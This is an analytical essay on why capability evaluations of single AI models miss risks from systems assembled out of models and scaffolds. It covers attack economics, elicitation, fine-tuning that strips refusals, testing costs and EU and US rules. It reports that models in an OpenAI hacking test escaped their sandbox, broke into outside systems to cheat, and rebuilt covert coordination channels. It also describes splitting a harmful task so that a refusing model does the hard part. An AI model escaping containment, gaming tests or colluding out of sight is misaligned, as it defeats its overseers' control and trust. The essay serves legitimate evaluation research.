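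1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how and where someone uses it. A phishing email may read exactly like a real reminder about a deadline, and the harm lies in the page it links to.
2. The model often doesn't know that context, because the user can leave it out.
3. A model therefore can't refuse every harmful use without refusing many harmless ones. To be certain of never writing a phishing email, it would have to stop writing emails.
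4. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mostly outside the model, in things like email filters, and nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where people will use it.

The first step is hard to dispute as a general rule, but Narayanan and Kapoor name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

The second step fits the chatbots of 2024 better than today's agents. An agent that spends hours inside a company's network may read staff lists, contracts and security warnings that give it plenty of clues about where it is. But its operator can still lie about having permission. According to the FBI, the models that Artex's users preferred had no visible safeguards against a job described as a penetration test.

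A company that hosts a model can look for such lies across all of a customer's requests, but it can't do this for someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think checking across requests is much easier than having the model judge each request separately, and they count it as a possible advantage of closed models.

The third step depends on how many harmless uses a refusal would block. Refusing to write emails would be absurd, but refusing detailed help with a dangerous virus would inconvenience relatively few people. This gives some support to Cullen O'Keefe's reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that intervening in the model itself sometimes makes sense, and that blanket rules for or against it don't help.

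Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and hacking tasks, so a single safety rating for the model couldn't describe both products.

The argument is weaker for capability. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra can get through AISI's hardest network depends on its tools and time limit, not on why somebody wants to get in. A test can therefore measure a skill without showing how much harm will follow.

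CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's existing money, expertise and equipment to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds rungs. The same help from AI can be enough for a well-equipped laboratory and far too little for a beginner. In one experiment that CSIS cites, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for producing a virus as people who had only the internet. Yet the trial with 153 beginners found no significant effect of AI on whether they finished the laboratory work. A test of written plans alone would have overstated the danger from people like them.

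### Cheaper attacks with no new ability

An attack is profitable on average only if a victim is worth more to the attacker than a successful break-in costs. In the campaign against more than 1,200 websites, a successful break-in cost about $50.

If a person could do the same job equally well but at a hundred times the cost, the break-even point would be $5,000. Using an agent therefore makes every organisation whose data is worth between $50 and $5,000 worth attacking, even though the agent can do nothing that the person couldn't. The NCSC similarly found that the autumn attacks used old weaknesses but were faster and cheaper.

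A threshold based only on ability doesn't account for a fall in price. To decide whether a model is a Critical cyber risk, OpenAI asks whether it can build certain attacks or carry them out without human help. Such a test wouldn't flag a cheap model that is no better than last year's best, even if it let ten times as many people carry out attacks. The DeepSeek models that attackers used most with Artex were popular partly because they were cheap.

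Some thresholds do take scale into account. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle tier for hacking covers models that can automate existing attacks and increase their number. But the severe harms that OpenAI wants to prevent include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A thousand separate break-ins that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would come close to $1 billion on its own.

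Companies could include cost in their thresholds, as Anthropic already has. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way for models to reach the threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

### When testing the strongest model is enough

Developers have a good reply to some of this. If they remove the refusals from the strongest model available and try hard to elicit its capabilities, that model should be able to do anything that an assembly of weaker models can do. Its test result would then be an upper limit for any such assembly.

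The reply works for the invented pair above. Without its refusals, the strong model might complete 95% of the easy parts and 90% of the hard ones. It would then complete 86% of whole tasks alone, compared with 72% for the pair, so testing that version would have revealed the danger. Jones and colleagues tested Claude with its refusals in place. Their results are evidence against relying on tests of the finished product, but not against testing a model's underlying skill.

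*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Practice has since improved in at least some cases. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Opus 5 without refusals could run an online manipulation campaign, and whether the finished model would refuse.

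A developer that tests both versions might find that its model has a dangerous skill, see that the finished version refuses to use it, and conclude that attackers can't get at the skill. That conclusion may be wrong if attackers pair the finished model with another model, because it can refuse every request that looks harmful and still do the hardest part of the work in response to harmless-looking requests.

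A test of a single model gives a reliable upper limit on capability only under three conditions. The model must be the best available at every part of the task. Until the next test, outsiders must be unable to get better performance from it than the testers did. The question must also be whether an attack is possible at all, not how many people can afford it.

A company can't meet the requirement about the best model by testing its own model if competitors have better ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Even two equally strong models may succeed at different tasks. In Vidoc Security's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time and GPT-5.4 never did. If two models each solve half of a set of tasks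 and their failures are unrelated, together they solve three quarters.

Elicitation is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies were leaving out an important case, a version trained to be as good as possible at one dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and he found limited evidence that it was doing so. A reader added that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the model is released, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. OpenAI accepts the general point. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound and adds safety margins. To cover the gain that Wei and colleagues measured, it would have to treat a score of 58% as at least 81%.

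An upper limit is also reassuring only when it is low. While GPT-5.6 Sol was failing to break into AISI's hardest network, it was reasonable to think that nobody could build a successful agent from weaker models. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded there, but that does not show what someone could do with a weaker model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone worried about improvised attacks therefore has to test the parts that attackers can get.

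Some risks call for testing one particular model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to CSIS, they broke into systems at Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No outsider had assembled the system that did this. Anthropic has a threshold for a related danger, an AI system that a company relies on so heavily that it could sabotage the training of its successors. That danger depends on the model's behavior and access, and the models that other people can download make little difference to it.

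The models' environment also mattered in OpenAI's case. By one account that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat several weeks before the break-in. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days.

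## How evaluations can cover assembled systems

Testing one finished model in one scaffold reveals little about what other people will later build with it. Evaluators can use six methods to learn some of what such a test misses.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing in the best public scaffolds | A model, several free scaffolds and a set of tasks | A success rate and a cost for each combination |
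| Worst-case fine-tuning | A model's weights, training data on a dangerous subject and computing power | The score of a version trained to be as dangerous as possible |
| Safety margin | A test score and an estimate of later improvement | A higher score to compare with the threshold |
| Repeated testing after release | The same model with newer tools | The change in its score over time |
| Uplift trial | People randomly assigned to work with or without AI | The difference AI made to what they achieved |
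| Field tracking | Code repositories, malware, internet scans and incident reports | A partial list of what attackers use |

### What each method misses

Testing in public scaffolds comes closest to what an improviser does. One scaffold isn't enough, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did better in different ones, and even a test with every popular scaffold misses the private ones. Scores can also be too high, because agents sometimes cheat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose testing centre is CAISI, advises evaluators to read the records of each run, close loopholes in the tasks and state clearly what an agent may do. Evaluators have no common standard for how much effort to put into getting the best performance from a system, and the UK AI Security Institute has called for shared tools and norms.

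Worst-case fine-tuning reveals skills that prompts and tools don't bring out, but it can still fall short. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or may need more examples than the testers have.

METR recommends a safety margin to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders, especially if someone steals the weights. The size of the margin depends on a guess about how large those improvements will be. In METR's own experiment, better tools and prompts added 8 percentage points to an agent's score, while Wei and colleagues' methods added about 23. If a company's threshold is 50% and its model scores 35%, the model passes with an 8-point margin but fails with a 23-point one.

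Repeated testing replaces some of that guesswork with measurement, but the use of a system can change greatly between tests. Artex went from release to heavy criminal use in about three months, so a developer that tested every six months could have run no tests in that time. If an open-weight model gets a bad result, its developer also can't withdraw the copies people already have.

Uplift trials measure what people can do, which no automatic test does. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states achieve with and without a model. But a trial needs about 400 people, more than twice as many as took part in the biology trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. The model and scaffold the participants used may also be out of date by the time the trial ends.

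Field tracking shows which combinations attackers choose, but only where they leave traces. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Such models often pass through several people in different countries, so it can be hard to work out where one came from or who is using it. Tracking also can't detect an attack that nobody has tried yet.

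### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Few people assembling a system from commercial parts have those resources, so the assumption is suitably pessimistic.

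The researchers used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. They first rewarded gpt-oss for answering requests it normally refused. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed about the same.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and to answer specialist questions. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it trailed human experts most. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to find hidden text. The model had a command line, security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

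| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, a closed OpenAI model | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model's biology scores rose considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in procedures. In the outside tests, run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

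Training barely improved the model's hacking. It had never refused those tasks before training, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. On five simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Most of the model's failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

The success rate rose slowly with more attempts. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some code, but probably not on a live network.

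Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small for two main reasons. First, the fine-tuned model was weaker overall than o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Second, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss did without a browser. The 2026 conference version of the paper concludes that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

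OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models it was compared with, so it underestimated those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. That makes the conclusion about biology more convincing. The hacking result is less reassuring about assembled systems. The researchers used simple scaffolds and did not combine gpt-oss with other models, and they acknowledged that better scaffolds or additional models might have raised its scores. A better scaffold can reduce some of the failures they saw, such as poor handling of time limits.

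### When every step is small

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models available at the time. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one for free. But each release also raises the baseline used to judge the next one.

Suppose ten companies release open models one after another, and each model scores 4 points higher on a dangerous task than the best open model before it. If the score started at 20%, the tenth model scores 60%, yet every company can truthfully report that it added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, so that risk doesn't reach a high level over a series of releases without any one clear jump.

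One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for instance at the best open model of January 2025. The tenth company would then have to report an increase of 40 points. But if it withheld its model for that reason, attackers could still download the ninth company's model, which scores 56%. A fixed baseline is therefore more useful for deciding how urgently hospitals and software makers need better defences than for deciding whether to allow one more release.

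An absolute threshold can stop the increase if every developer respects it. At a limit of 50%, the eighth model, at 52%, would be the first to fail. If its developer releases it anyway, the developers of the ninth and tenth can again claim that their models add little.

### The cost of testing combinations

Testing 20 models in ten scaffolds on five tasks, with ten runs each, takes 10,000 runs. Runs on AISI's simulated network cost between $1.19 and about $85 each, depending on the model, so the full set would cost between about $12,000 and $850,000. Each new model adds 500 runs, or up to $42,500. Testing all 190 pairs of models instead of single models takes 95,000 runs and could cost $8 million.

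Besides computing, evaluators have to pay for staff time and secure isolation. Spending ten minutes checking each of 10,000 runs for cheating takes nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. People also have to build the tasks, which took five months for AISI's hardest network. Tests with strong hacking agents need secure isolation because the agents may escape, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

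Ten runs per combination give imprecise results. A combination that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. Thirty failures in a row would lower that limit to below 10%.

Evaluators can get more precise results for less money by concentrating on the combinations that matter most. They might first give all 200 combinations of model and scaffold two runs at one short task, which takes 400 runs. Then they could pick twelve for thorough testing:

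- the four strongest, which show what is possible
- the four cheapest, which show how many people could afford an attack
- the four that attackers use most, which show what defenders face now

Thirty runs of each on all five tasks add 1,800 runs, for a total of 2,200. At the same prices, all 2,200 runs cost between about $2,600 and $187,000.

"Cheapest" should mean the lowest cost per success. A $1.19 run that works 2% of the time costs about $60 per success, while an $85 run that works 90% of the time costs about $94. If the cheaper run worked only 1% of the time, it would cost $119 per success, more than the $85 run.

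The shortcut will miss some dangerous combinations. A combination that succeeds half the time at the short task will fail both of its first two runs a quarter of the time. A model that is poor at the short task might be unusually good at one of the other tasks. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by running the short task more times, and the second by giving the full test to a few combinations chosen at random.

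### Testing a system that nobody owns

No one is clearly responsible for testing a DeepSeek model inside someone's modified copy of Artex. DeepSeek made only the model, Artex's developer made only the original scaffold, and the person who combined them may be a criminal.

Model developers know their own models best, and before release they can test versions that don't refuse requests. They can easily run those versions in popular free scaffolds, and they can also download competitors' open models, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. But a company has a commercial interest in how its competitors' models look, and it can't test another company's closed model before its release.

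Government institutes have less of a commercial stake and can test models they don't own. CAISI's program includes quick evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An institute could therefore run the same scaffolds on open and closed models, sometimes before the public can.

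A scaffold's developer could run a standard set of tests on each new version. That might work for a company's product, but not for the thousands of copies of Artex that its developer doesn't control. A good test result also wouldn't make a hacking tool safe, because a tool that works better is more useful to an attacker.

Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can't test every upload, but they can see which models and scaffolds are spreading. Their download figures would help an institute choose which combinations to test, though the most popular ones may not be those that attackers use. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that sites hosting models set terms of service that reduce misuse, and monitor and report evidence of it.

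Government institutes are best placed to test combinations of parts, because they can publish comparable results for products from many companies. Developers would still need to test their own models in the leading public scaffolds, since only they can delay a release.

### What rules and guidance require

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

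The code requires signatories to draw out as much of a model's capability in testing as a relevant attacker could, using measures such as better scaffolds, more computing per attempt and fine-tuning. They must also test the model in the ways people are likely to use it. These include using scaffolds already in use with similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. A signatory that knows attackers run similar models in Artex would therefore seem to need to test its model with an equivalent scaffold.

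Several other provisions bear on assembled systems:

- The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.
- Access to other AI models counts as a possible source of risk.
- Outside evaluators must get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed.
- Companies must monitor models after release, and the suggested methods include watching software repositories and known malware.
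- A company must update its report on a model if new tools or uses undermine its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. For its most capable models it must usually do so every six months anyway.

The baseline problem appears in the code too. A company can skip some requirements, including outside testing, if its new model is about as safe as a "reference" model, and it may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, those increases could add up. The code limits this by requiring that a reference model either passed a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code was published. Companies must also set absolute levels of capability for the main risks.

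A separate exemption lets companies skip the code's security measures for any model less capable than one that is free to download. Guarding weights that are worse than the free ones achieves little, but the exemption covers more models each time open models improve.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also commission independent evaluations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

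These powers cover few of the people who build assembled systems. The code's safety chapter applies to advanced models, not to systems built from them. Its chairs expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Signatories must report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved, but they may never learn this if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

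American guidance is voluntary. In its draft on misuse, NIST advises developers to use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning to get the best performance they can from a model, and to allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did. NIST also asks them to consider whether a model makes attacks cheaper or more frequent, factors missing from many capability thresholds. It suggests using the tools attackers already have as the baseline, but that baseline has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison. NIST closed its second round of comments in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the comments as still under review.

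Advice on testing agents is newer and less complete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, published in January 2026, on automated tests of models and agents. NIST expects to cover other kinds of test later. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent tests because they raise extra questions, such as how to design the scaffold, and refers readers to other guides.

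Developers' own frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, leave more to the company's judgement. METR's model framework, which is based on the EU code, sets points during development and after release at which a company runs either a quick test or a full one (METR, 2025).

Published practice has varied. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code's elicitation requirement. It noted that Anthropic had varied the amount of computing allowed per attempt in its hacking and weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight models in the comparison are now at least a year old.

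### Where testing effort should go

One argument for keeping most effort on the strongest models is that testing them gives earlier warning. Testing Mythos Preview gave software makers months to prepare before a comparable model was free to download, while testing cheap combinations that spring would not have. The strongest models also supply skills to weaker ones, through distillation or by doing the hard part of a divided task. A developer that finds a problem before release can still fix the model or hold it back.

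Evaluators who looked only at the best closed models would miss changes in price and convenience. Testing those models would not have shown how cheap attacks with Artex and DeepSeek's models had become, or which neglected systems such attacks could break into. It could also have missed a cheap model that worked unusually well with a particular scaffold.

Those gaps are the main argument for moving effort towards cheap, widely used combinations. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. Tests of what attackers already use can help a hospital decide which weaknesses to fix first, but developers have little reason to pay for tests of other companies' products.

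But a program that tested only popular combinations would find a new capability after it had spread, when nobody could withdraw it. It would miss rare, severe attacks by groups that can afford better tools. It would also miss dangers inside AI companies, such as unreleased models that escape from a test.

Evaluators must divide skilled people and secure test networks between the two kinds of testing, and these are a tighter limit than money. A thorough test of twelve combinations would cost at most about $187,000 in computing at AISI's prices, so a government institute could probably afford one every few months. Specialists should still spend most of their time on the strongest models, because tests of those models can still change what gets released. They should also test cheap combinations regularly, and spend more time on them when field tracking shows attackers moving to a new model or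 scaffold.
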